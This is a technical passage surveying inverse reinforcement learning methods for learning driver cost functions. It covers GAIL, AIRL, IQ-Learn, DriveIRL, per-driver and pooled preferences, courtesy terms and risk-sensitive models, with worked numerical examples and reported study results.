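Gaussian processes allow more freedom. They estimate the cost of a situation from the costs of similar situations, using a formula to measure similarity. Far from the data, the estimate returns to a default value and its stated uncertainty grows, so a planner can at least detect that the estimate is unreliable. However, Fu, Luo and Levine object in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the method still depends on people to design good features.

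Maximum-entropy deep IRL, which Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner proposed in 2015, puts a neural network in place of the weighted sum and leaves the rest of the maximum-entropy model unchanged. If Θ stands for all the network's parameters, the slope of the log-likelihood for one demonstration is

(average of ∂C/∂Θ under the model) − (∂C/∂Θ for the demonstration)

In a weighted sum, ∂C/∂w is the feature that w multiplies, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between expected and observed features. Training a network passes the same difference back through the layers to adjust every parameter. A network's log-likelihood can have several peaks, unlike that of a weighted sum, so the result may depend on the parameters' random starting values.

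Computing the average under the model still requires summing over all possible trajectories. Fu and colleagues note that the 2015 experiments used only simple problems that a computer could solve exactly. Driving researchers soon tried other methods. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (2016), Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated car's distance sensors. After a few rounds, the car changed lanes without colliding.

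Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, trains a second network to generate trajectories. It estimates the normalising sum from M of them:

Z ≈ (1/M) × Σⱼ exp(−C(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

Here q(ξⱼ) is the probability that the generator produces trajectory ξⱼ. Dividing by it corrects for trajectories that turn up too often. Suppose that three of four generated trajectories overtake the slow truck and one follows it, so that q is 0.75 for overtaking and 0.25 for following. The estimate is then

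(3exp(−b)/0.75 + exp(−a)/0.25) / 4 = exp(−b) + exp(−a)

which is the correct sum for the two options. Without the correction, the extra copies made drivers seem to mind closeness more than delay.

The estimate becomes unstable if the generator rarely produces low-cost trajectories, because each one that does appear then counts heavily. Guided cost learning therefore trains the generator to produce low-cost trajectories while it trains the cost. Training both takes data and careful tuning, and the method gave useless predictions when Wu and colleagues fitted it to 80 roundabout trajectories.

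### Why adversarial imitation leaves no cost behind

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a cost when the goal is only to make a car act like the demonstrator. They started with a cost that can be any function of state and action, and proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning then yields a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

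With unlimited recordings, that would be perfect imitation. With a finite number, the learned policy must never do anything that is missing from the recordings, even if the demonstrator just had no occasion to do it. A completely unrestricted cost function therefore adds nothing to the recordings, and some restriction is needed to determine how the planner treats unrecorded situations. But if the restriction is too tight, and no weighted sum of the features describes the demonstrator well, a policy that matches the feature averages can still drive quite differently.

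Their method, known as GAIL, replaces the fixed features with a classifier called a discriminator. For each state and action, the discriminator D gives the probability that the pair came from the learned policy and not from the human. The objective is

E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_human[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to increase this quantity and the policy π to reduce it. H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ sets how strongly the method favours varied behaviour. In effect, log D is a temporary cost that is low for actions that look human.

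In the truck example, suppose the learned policy overtakes half the time and the humans 70 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives overtaking a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.42 and following 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.63. The cost of overtaking is lower by ln(1.5), or about 0.41, so the policy overtakes more often. Once it matches the humans at 70 per cent, both values are 0.5 and the two costs are equal. The costs then no longer reflect the humans' preference for overtaking, so a planner on a new road couldn't use them to choose between overtaking and following.

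For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count GAIL fully as IRL. GAIL still works well for imitation. In nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon found that it nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. But GAIL needed a lot of simulation, about as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

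### The conditions for a reward that transfers

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. Fu and colleagues let D stand for the probability that a pair came from the human, the reverse of GAIL's convention, and give it a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the computer already knows, so training changes only f. When the policy matches the humans, D is again one half everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the human probability of the action. For the truck, f is ln(0.7) for overtaking and ln(0.3) for following. The difference is 0.85, exactly the preference that the maximum-entropy fit found.

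This f is still a poor guide to other roads, because it rates each action by how often the human took it in the training environment. To separate what the human wanted from what suited that environment, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping, and h is there to absorb it. What remains in g should be the reward. They proved that a reward learned this way leads to the right behaviour under any new dynamics (the rules by which one state follows another) if

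1. the true reward depends only on the state and not on the action;
2. the learned reward has the same restriction;
3. chains of direct links connect all states, as in the result of Cao and colleagues;
4. the learned reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, in every state.

The proof that AIRL finds such a reward also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. *f-IRL* (2020) reaches a similar result without a separate shaping network, but it too requires the true reward to depend only on the state.

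In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Optimising AIRL's state-only reward produced a new crawling gait and a score of 130. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −59 and did not move the robot forward. Optimising the true reward scored 316, so AIRL's reward was useful but fell well short of the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the robot is unchanged. On the standard Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward.

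All of these conditions are hard to meet in driving. Including acceleration in the state lets the reward penalise hard braking, but jerk then becomes the action, and drivers dislike jerk too. Other road users respond unpredictably, so the same action can have different outcomes.

The links fail even in a very simple model of a car, in which the car moves at its current speed in each time step before the driver's acceleration changes that speed. All the states that the driver can reach in one step from a given state then have the same position, so no chain of links connects two different positions, and the data cannot rule out a shaping term that depends on position. This may do little harm, because position follows from speed in the same way on ice as on a dry road, and the term would cancel on both.

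The fourth condition matters most for unusual roads, because the theorem covers new dynamics only among states where the demonstrator's behaviour is already known. If nobody recorded a state with a police officer in the road, the theorem does not constrain the network's reward for that state.

### Learning one function instead of two

GAIL and AIRL train two networks against each other, which makes the results sensitive to small choices in the training. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by learning a single function Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. Once Q is known, so are the other two quantities:

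P(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, ·))

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) = ln Σ exp(Q(s′, ·))

The first line gives the policy and the second the reward. Each candidate Q determines its own best policy, so a computer can search for the Q that best explains the demonstrations without training two networks against each other. Because acceleration can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral, and the method trains a second network to approximate the policy. Even then, the two networks are not trained against each other.

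In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He (2023) used IQ-Learn to study how people drive behind automated cars. From Waymo's recordings, they took 264 cases of a person following an automated car on a straight stretch of highway for at least 15 seconds, and kept 201 that fell into either a calmer or a more aggressive group. The state consisted of the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. They trained on 80 per cent of each group and simulated the rest. They repeated the test on 1,345 cases from the older NGSIM recordings, in which people followed other people. The table gives the error in the gap as a share of its typical size.

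| Model | Calmer drivers | Aggressive drivers | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.252 |
| GAIL | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.269 |
| IDM (car-following formula) | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.288 |
| AIRL | 0.326 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| LSTM (network that predicts acceleration) | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.398 |

IQ-Learn had the lowest error throughout. But IDM, a formula with five fitted parameters, beat both AIRL and the LSTM on all three sets, so flexibility did not guarantee accuracy. The learned models' reported errors are probably too low, because Wen and colleagues checked each model on the test cases during training and kept the version that did best there. For the calmer drivers, the test set had only about 18 cases.

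The learned reward is harder to interpret than a list of weights. Wen and colleagues plot it as coloured maps of two measurements at a time, with the third held at its average, and warn that some of the apparent preferences may change if the third value does.

The learned reward may not carry over to other roads either, because the formula for r subtracts a V that reflects how traffic behaved during training. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on a simulated hopping robot, but they list this dependence on the environment as a limitation that prevents simple transfer. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still uses IQ-Learn to extract a reward model, though for a placement problem rather than driving.

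### A network that sets the weights

In a first study, *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen (2019) kept a weighted sum of 12 features and used maximum-entropy IRL only to tune the weights. Their planner generated about 4,000 trajectories at each planning step. They fitted separate weights for straight and curvy roads, then measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from a human drive on other stretches.

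| Starting weights | Reduction in distance, straight road | Reduction in distance, curvy road |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 43% |
| Tuned by an expert | 22% | 4% |

The learned weights did better than even the expert's, but by only 4 per cent on curves. The comparison also favoured IRL somewhat, because the expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while IRL fitted each of its sets to a single type of road.

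Separate weights for each type of road require somebody to list the types in advance. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, replaced the list with a network that sets the weights anew at every planning step:

C(ξ) = w₁(x)f₁(ξ) + w₂(x)f₂(ξ) + … + w₁₅(x)f₁₅(ξ)

Here x describes the situation through the features and actions of all the trajectories the planner has just generated. The features stay fixed. The gradient with respect to the network's parameters is the usual difference between expected and observed features, multiplied by how much each parameter affects the weights. The planner averages the weights over several recent steps to keep the driving smooth.

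The researchers drove a course in the centre of Hamburg three times and divided it into training and test stretches. They compared the network with a method that sorts the demonstrations into clusters and learns weights for each cluster, and with a weighted sum fitted separately to each of the four known situations.

| Test stretch | Against the clustered weights | Against weights fitted to that situation |
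|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% closer to the human | about equal |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% closer | about equal |
| Stopping and starting at lights | about equal | 13% closer |
| Following a lane | further away | further away |

The network did about as well as a person who sorts the situations by hand, without needing that person. On the simplest stretch it did worse than both alternatives, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that its weights, unlike those of a fixed weighted sum, varied too much there. In both studies, the researchers switched off the prediction of other road users and considered only roads and stationary objects, so the results don't cover the trade-off between delay and closeness behind a slow truck.

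### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

The DriveIRL planner of Phan-Minh and colleagues gives the network more freedom and handles real traffic. It passes six groups of hand-designed measurements, such as time to collision, distance to the car ahead and maximum jerk, through separate small networks. Another layer adjusts each result based on the others, and a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of the adjusted results. The model has about 88,700 parameters.

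Its data set contained 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or 556 hours, and three fifths of it was used for training. To learn good following behaviour, the researchers removed every scene in which the driver changed lanes or moved far from the lane. The 50 to 150 candidates in a typical scene differ mainly in how hard they brake or accelerate. No amount of such data could show how drivers weigh overtaking a truck against staying behind it.

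The safety filter screens the candidates before scoring. It assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The filter discards the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres.

The team varied the design in 1,000 simulated scenes, where other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

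| Version | Safety score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.925 | 0.001 |
| All measurements fed into one network | 0.816 | 0.009 |
| Each measurement scored alone | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| Full model without time to collision | 0.865 | 0.055 |

The collision rates are so low that they rest on few events. The least structured network had the lowest safety score. Scoring each measurement alone, the design closest to a weighted sum, led to more collisions than letting the measurements interact. Removing one hand-designed measurement, time to collision, raised the collision rate more than either change of network, so the flexible cost still depended heavily on somebody knowing that this measurement matters.

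The study mainly compared DriveIRL with IDM, on 3,000 other scenes, and did not include a plain weighted sum. Without the filter, DriveIRL's average distance from the human drive was 2.35, against 4.48 for IDM, and its collision rate was 0.003, against 0.005. With the filter, its collision rate fell to 0.001.

On the Las Vegas Strip, with a person ready to take over, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour without the filter, but only where the test rules required it once the filter was added. This is too little driving to show that the filter helped, because even at the earlier rate of undesired behaviour, the car would have had about a one-in-five chance of driving 6.9 miles without any. The operator had to take over at roadworks, at bus stops and whenever the car had to yield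 to an emergency vehicle, so the test excluded many of the conditions in which a learned cost is most likely to fail.

### Freedom where the recordings stop

Where there are no data, a planner can rely only on the fixed form of its cost function, even though that form is a source of error where data are plentiful. Suppose the cost of a time gap h is 2e^(−h), and that neither the recordings nor the candidates include a gap below one second. A weighted sum with the feature e^(−h) learns the weight 2 from longer gaps and gives a gap of 0.3 seconds a cost of 1.48, about twice the cost at one second. A network can reproduce the same curve above one second and still give a gap of 0.3 seconds any cost, even one lower than the cost at one second.

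On ordinary roads, direct comparisons show little or no gain from a network to justify that risk. In the city planner of Huang, Liu and colleagues, a network was slightly less accurate than a weighted sum with seven weights, and on car routes in Google Maps another gained less than one percentage point. Both networks had thousands of examples or more, so a shortage of data does not obviously explain these results. A network is easier to justify where the right trade-off clearly changes with the situation, as on the Hamburg turns, or where measurements matter in combination, as in DriveIRL.

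This evidence dates from 2019 to 2023. Apart from the reward models that developers now use to train driving policies, recent IRL work on driving has not clearly moved to networks. *HAD-Gen* (2025) and Morales and Ferreri (2026) both learned weighted sums.

A network that outputs weights for fixed features is a sensible compromise. The features keep the curves that people chose, so a gap of 0.3 seconds is still penalized more than a gap of one second as long as the weight is positive. An engineer can also list the weights behind each decision. But the network can get the weights wrong. The one in *Driving Style Encoder* has no limits on its output, so a weight could be enormous or negative in an unfamiliar situation. It also has no input that measures weather or grip, so it could not learn to keep a longer gap in snow even from recordings of driving in snow.

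Features that never varied in the recordings cause a new problem in a network. When a weighted sum is fitted to recordings from dry roads, the weight on skid risk stays at its starting value. In a network, the same inner layers produce all the weights, so training that improves the weight on delay can also shift the weight on skid risk in either direction, without any evidence about skids. Engineers can prevent this by setting that weight to a fixed value by hand, as Huang and colleagues did for collisions, and by forcing the others to stay positive and below a maximum. This removes some of the network's flexibility where the recordings could not have guided it.

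## What if drivers want different things?

Suppose half of the 100 drivers behind the slow truck always overtake and the other half never do. Fitting one cost to all of them gives a − b = 0, which describes a driver who is indifferent between overtaking and following, even though none of the 100 drivers is indifferent.

The model still correctly predicts that 50 per cent of drivers overtake the first truck, but it is wrong about what happens when the same drivers meet a second one. It predicts that a quarter of them overtake both trucks, a quarter overtake neither and half overtake exactly one, when in fact half overtake both and half overtake neither.

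Adding recordings from behind the faster truck, which causes half a unit of delay, makes the fit worse. If the same people overtake it, the fit must satisfy both a − b = 0 and a/2 − b = 0, so both weights must be zero. The fitted model then implies that drivers care about neither delay nor closeness, although each driver's preference is strong enough to determine every choice.

With only one choice from each driver, 50 overtakers out of 100 fit an indifferent population and a divided one equally well. A second choice from each driver distinguishes the two, because about half of a group of indifferent drivers would choose differently the second time, whereas none of the drivers here do. Researchers therefore need to record the same person making several decisions. In their 2020 study, Sun and colleagues point out that most data sets of vehicle motion come from public roads and mix drivers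 with different, unknown preferences without labelling them.

### A separate cost for each driver

Huang and colleagues tested the separate weights in their 2020 highway model on 100 cars, half of which changed lanes, from recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Each car took 50 to 70 seconds to cover the stretch, and the researchers drew 50 five-second windows from each trip. They fitted each driver's weights to 35 randomly chosen windows and tested them on the other 15. For comparison, they fitted one shared cost function to 150 windows from 20 cars.

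Their accuracy measure, "human likeness", is an error, so lower is better. It is the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest endpoint among the three candidate trajectories to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Average error on test windows |
|---|---|
| Separate cost for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One cost for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Car-following and lane-changing formulas | 4.50 m |
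| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

Separate cost functions reduced the error by 23 per cent compared with the shared one. The last two models were at a disadvantage because each produces only one trajectory, while the others had three attempts. In the fitted weights, most drivers gave a high weight to risk from the cars ahead and behind, but they varied in how much they cared about speed, comfort and making others brake.

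The comparison probably overstates the benefit of fitting a separate cost function to each driver. Each trip lasted about a minute but supplied 50 windows of five seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by roughly four seconds, and nearly every test window shares most of its driving with a window used for fitting. The personal weights may therefore reflect the traffic in that minute as much as the driver's lasting preferences. Recordings of the same driver on another day would separate the two, but the data set has none.

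The test also relied on the recorded movements of other cars. When Huang and colleagues used forecasts instead, the error with separate cost functions rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with the shared cost function hardly changed, at 2.72 metres. This reduced the advantage of separate cost functions to 15 per cent.

### Sharing data between drivers

Fitting a separate cost for each driver leaves less data for each fit. The rule of thumb gave a shortfall of 0.1 for one driver's 35 windows, but it treats them as independent. A minute of driving contains only about 12 windows that do not overlap, and with 12 demonstrations the shortfall is 0.29. If one cost were fitted to 1,000 such drivers, the shortfall would be 0.0003. The rule is rough for so few demonstrations, but separate costs predict better only if drivers differ by enough to make up for the less precise weights.

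There is a compromise called partial pooling, in which each driver has a personal weight but the model assumes that these weights cluster around a population average. For one weight, the estimate is approximately

(own estimate/σ² + population average/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where σ is the standard error of the driver's own estimate and τ is the spread of the true weights between drivers. Suppose that the average of a − b is 0.85 and the spread is 1. A driver who overtook two trucks out of five has an own estimate of ln(2/3), or −0.41, with a standard error of 0.91. Partial pooling moves this to 0.17, which corresponds to a 54 per cent chance of overtaking. For a driver who overtook 40 trucks out of 100, the result is −0.36, because that many recordings outweigh the population average. For a driver with no recordings, the result is the population average.

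Studies of car-following formulas already use this method. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) draws each driver's parameters from a distribution shared by all drivers, and predicts that fitting each driver separately will work less well when a driver appears in only one recording. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) likewise describes partial pooling as a way to keep individual differences while reducing overfitting. Both studies estimate the parameters of a formula rather than the weights of a cost function, but the statistical problem is the same.

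Some tasks may hardly need personal weights. Morales and Ferreri fitted one cost function to all their riders of small electric vehicles, then repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out one pair of riders and testing on that pair. On a scale where 1 is the top of the candidate list and 0.5 is chance, the riders' real choices ranked 0.898 on average, and between 0.848 and 0.934 for every pair. One set of weights thus worked well for new riders. The task was simple, though, and riders can still differ in their preferences even when their real choices rank high among many candidates.

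### A distribution of costs

A car has no personal cost function for a driver it hasn't met before, so Sun and colleagues tried to infer one from the first part of the driver's trajectory. They used 270 recordings of cars driving through roundabouts in Germany and the United States with little traffic around them. They fitted on 210 and tested on the other 60. The features they used to describe each trajectory were deviation from a desired speed, acceleration and jerk.

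Two methods were compared with fitting a single cost to all drivers. The first sorts the training trajectories into three clusters with similar feature values, fits a cost to each cluster and assigns a new driver to the most likely cluster. The second fits a separate cost to each training trajectory. For a new driver, it finds the trajectories with the most similar features and averages their costs, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows the average distance between predicted and real positions.

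| Method | Simulated data | Real roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| One cost | 0.056 m | 9.91 m |
| Clusters (two simulated, three real) | 0.0098 m | 8.67 m |
| Nearest trajectories (one simulated, 19 real) | 0.0032 m | 6.46 m |

On clean simulated data, using only the most similar trajectory gave the best predictions, but on real data, adding more improved them. Sun and colleagues explain that the real recordings were noisy and sparse, so a cost fitted to only a few of them was unreliable. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that fitting an individual driver's cost requires data from other drivers. The 35 per cent gain over a single cost is probably somewhat optimistic, since it was measured with 19 neighbours, the number that gave the best result.

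The method assumes that trajectories with similar features come from similar preferences. That is plausible on a nearly empty roundabout, but in dense traffic a patient driver and an impatient one may produce similar trajectories because both have to drive slowly.

The same driver can also behave differently from one run to the next. Ozkan and colleagues had one driver repeat nine car-following scenarios 30 times each in a simulator, and the speeds varied a good deal between repetitions. They fitted a cost function to each three-second stretch of driving, then fitted a joint probability distribution to all the resulting weights to capture how they vary together. Drawing weights from this distribution produces a range of plausible trajectories instead of one. On five held-out runs of each scenario, the average of these trajectories had a speed error of 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for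 an earlier model with a single cost function. The acceleration error fell from 0.77 to 0.56 m/s².

These gains of 24 and 27 per cent concern variation within one person, so they do not show how well the method captures differences between people. Three seconds of driving is also very little data for fitting several weights, so part of the distribution may reflect estimation error rather than changes in what the driver wanted.

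### Groups that nobody labelled

Instead of fitting one cost function to all drivers or a separate one to each, we can sort drivers into a few groups and fit one to each group. If nobody has labelled the drivers, an algorithm has to find the groups and their cost functions together. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls matching trajectories to cost functions the "data association problem" and notes that it becomes harder when the number of groups is unknown.

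The usual solution, expectation maximisation, alternates between calculating how likely each driver is to belong to each group and refitting each group's cost with the drivers weighted by those probabilities. In the earlier example of the divided population, with three trucks per driver, suppose the starting guess is that group A overtakes 60 per cent of the time and group B 40 per cent. The chance of overtaking all three trucks is then 0.216 in group A and 0.064 in group B, so a driver who does so has a 77 per cent chance of belonging to group A. Refitting raises group A's rate of overtaking to 77 per cent and lowers group B's to 23 per cent. The next round gives 97 and 3 per cent, and the groups soon separate completely.

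With only one truck per driver, the same procedure returns its starting guess unchanged. An overtaker belongs to group A with a probability of 60 per cent, and refitting gives group A an overtaking rate of 60 per cent again.

The procedure can also settle on poor groups if it starts badly. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) clustered the demonstrations by their features to choose the starting groups, and proved that this gives nearly optimal costs if the groups behave differently enough. They used the method to find distinct driving styles in a large set of GPS recordings. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the data each group needs by having all groups share a network that builds features, with only the last part specific to each group. It also infers the number of groups, though its tests used simulated benchmarks.

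*HAD-Gen* groups drivers before fitting any cost functions and never revises the groups. It measures how much of each trip a driver spends at low, medium and high risk, based on the gap to the car ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It then labels the driver cautious, normal or aggressive and fits one cost function to each group. After further training in simulation, the resulting policies reached their goals 90.96 per cent of the time in a generalisation test, with collisions in 6.91 per cent of cases. Those figures reflect the simulation training as well as the grouping. Sorting by risk may also mistake the effects of traffic for differences between drivers, since a cautious driver on a crowded road spends more time close to other cars.

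A single label for each driver can be too coarse. In an example from the 2018 survey, the same drivers in the rightmost lane of a freeway behave differently before, during and after a merge.

### Adapting to a new driver from ten demonstrations

Meta-learning shares data by finding a good starting point for new fits. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, apply it to AIRL. Starting from common network parameters ω, they train for a while on each known driving style i, which gives parameters ωᵢ. They then move the starting point part of the way towards the average of the results:

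ω ← ω + β × average(ωᵢ − ω)

After many repetitions, a short period of training can adapt the parameters to any of the known driving styles, and perhaps to a new one.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated lane changes, with rule-based programs as the expert drivers. They trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of a conservative and a neutral style, then adapted to an aggressive style using 5 to 50. About ten demonstrations were enough for satisfactory driving. The table shows how far each method's distribution of speeds and accelerations was from the aggressive expert's.

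| Measure | Meta-learning | Ordinary pretraining on both styles | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Highest speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Lowest acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Lowest speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Meta-learning did best on every measure, although ordinary pretraining gave some of the improvement. The result is more impressive because the aggressive style lay outside the range of the two training styles. But the test covered only one new style, and styles written as rules by the same researchers probably have more in common than those of real drivers. Meta-learning also used 6,000 other demonstrations in addition to the ten.

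A system can also adapt to drivers by asking them what they want. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that IRL methods for personal driving styles often generalise poorly and depend on curated data sets. *Drive My Way* (2026) learns a user's long-term preferences and also sets the reward's parameters from spoken-style instructions and the driving context, with experts reviewing the result.

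### Drivers who care about others

Drivers may also differ in how much they care about other people. A cost function that includes only the driver's own delay, comfort and safety cannot explain why someone slows down to let another car in.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added a term for the inconvenience that a driver causes:

C = C_self + λ × max(0, C_other − C_alternative)

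C_other is the other driver's cost given the planned move, C_alternative is what that cost would have been otherwise, and λ is the weight on courtesy. If pulling in ahead of another driver raises that driver's cost from 1 to 3, the inconvenience is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the move adds 1 to the courteous driver's cost. If the move lowered the other driver's cost, the term would be zero, so the courteous driver gets no reward for doing favours.

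The result depends on what counts as "otherwise". The comparison can be with a world where the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or continues as before. In one simulation, a person wanted to turn right as the automated car approached from the left. The car yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third.

To find out whether drivers are courteous, the researchers fitted costs with and without a courtesy term to 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, then tested them on another 53. In the test, the paths planned with the term were closer to the human paths and left larger gaps for the driver behind. The study shows these gains in charts but doesn't state their size.

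Adding courtesy greatly changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. Either leaving out courtesy had badly distorted the selfish cost, or the lane-change data only loosely constrained these weights. In both cases, it would be risky to read the weights as what drivers want.

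Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a simpler form of courtesy, the feature for braking forced on others. Removing it raised the test error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres (6 per cent) with separate costs and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres (27 per cent) with the shared cost.

Courtesy as defined above is a single weight for all drivers. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, let it vary between people by using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how somebody balances their own outcome against another person's. They express it as an angle φ:

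utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward)

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is selfish, one at 45° gives both people equal weight, one at 90° is purely altruistic and one at −45° is competitive. Suppose that letting a car in leaves a driver one unit worse off and the other driver two units better off. The driver lets the car in if 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which means an angle above about 27°.

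This design needs little data from each person, because IRL learns the rewards from many drivers and only one number has to be estimated for the driver being observed. Schwarting and colleagues tested it on 92 merges from a highway ramp into congested traffic. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to the simplest model.

| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
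| Each driver treats others as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Angle estimated continuously during the merge | 0.753 |

The study reports this as a 25 per cent reduction in error, but the errors are squared, so the typical distance between predicted and real positions fell by only about 13 per cent. Most of the gain came from the angle, since letting selfish drivers respond to one another removed only 5 per cent of the squared error.

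The angle may not measure a personality trait. In one merge, the driver in the target lane first looked selfish, then more generous while dropping back to open a gap, and then selfish again once the other car was in. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others, perhaps mainly because they were running out of lane. The angle may partly compensate for errors in the shared reward. It can also be estimated only while two cars strongly affect each other. In a simulation with a known angle of 80°, the estimate was uncertain before the merge, accurate during it and wrong afterwards.

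### Different drivers in rare conditions

None of the comparisons by Huang, Sun, Ozkan or Schwarting and their colleagues measured whether the gain over a single cost function holds in rare conditions. Each team tested on the same highway, roundabouts or simulator scenarios that supplied its training data. Wang and colleagues tested on a new kind of driver, but in ordinary lane changes.

Fitting costs to groups or individual drivers will probably help less, and may even hurt, where data are scarce. If a data set contains 100 choices made in snow, a shared cost can use all of them, and the standard error for a choice like the one behind the truck is 0.22. Dividing the drivers into three equal groups leaves about 33 choices per group and raises the standard error to 0.38. If each driver has a separate cost, most drivers have no choices in snow to fit it to.

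Partial pooling can help here by separating differences between drivers from the effect of the weather. Suppose driver i puts weight wᵢ on closeness in dry conditions and snow adds the same amount s for everybody, so that the weight in snow is wᵢ + s. Ordinary recordings determine each wᵢ, and all 100 choices in snow help to estimate s. The model can then make a personal prediction for snow even for a driver never recorded in it. But if experienced winter drivers react less to snow than others, s is only an average, and 100 choices may be too few to reveal the difference.

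## What if drivers misperceive, plan briefly or weigh risk unevenly?

A driver who brakes late may care little about danger or may have seen the danger late. The maximum-entropy model treats both cases alike because it assumes that drivers know their situation and that their errors are random.

Suppose drivers approach a stationary queue and can brake early or late. Of those who notice the queue in time, 95 per cent brake early, so the cost of late braking is about 2.94 (ln 19) higher for them than that of early braking. But only 60 per cent notice it in time, and the rest brake late whatever they prefer. Drivers therefore brake early in 57 per cent of the recordings, and IRL gives a cost difference of ln(57/43), or 0.28.

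More recordings would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2.94. A car that plans with the learned cost then behaves badly even with excellent sensors. For example, if braking early also adds a cost of 0.5 in lost time, drivers who have seen the queue still brake early, but the planner brakes late.

The error matters less for predicting what drivers do, as long as visibility stays the same. In fog, perhaps only 30 per cent of drivers notice the queue in time and about 29 per cent brake early, but a model with no feature for visibility still predicts that 57 per cent will brake early.

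Researchers cannot separate a driver's preferences from errors using behaviour alone, so those who want to allow for imperfect drivers have to assume a particular kind of imperfection, and they have tried several.

### Drivers who fear unlikely outcomes

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that people judge an uncertain choice by its average cost. Their method covers alternatives such as conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over only the worst share of outcomes.

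For example, suppose that following has a cost of 1, while overtaking has a 1 per cent chance of a near miss with a cost of 50 and otherwise has no cost. The average cost of overtaking is 0.5, so a driver who goes by the average overtakes. A cautious driver who considers only the worst tenth of outcomes follows, because a near miss occurs in one in ten of those outcomes, which raises the average cost of overtaking to 5.

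Standard IRL can explain the cautious driver only by raising the cost of a near miss. A cost of 500 works here but leads to wrong predictions elsewhere. Suppose the driver faces an even chance of a near miss and can avoid it by swerving, at a cost of 100. The worst tenth of outcomes are all near misses, so the cautious driver puts the cost of carrying on at 50 and doesn't swerve. With a cost of 500 per near miss, standard IRL calculates an average cost of 250 for carrying on and predicts a swerve.

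Conditional value at risk is one of the "coherent" risk measures, each of which equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. When it averages the cost of the worst tenth of outcomes, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than ten times as likely as it really is. Majumdar and colleagues infer the set from people's choices. In a test with ten people playing a simulated driving game, their method reproduced styles from strongly risk-averse to risk-neutral and matched the players' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did.

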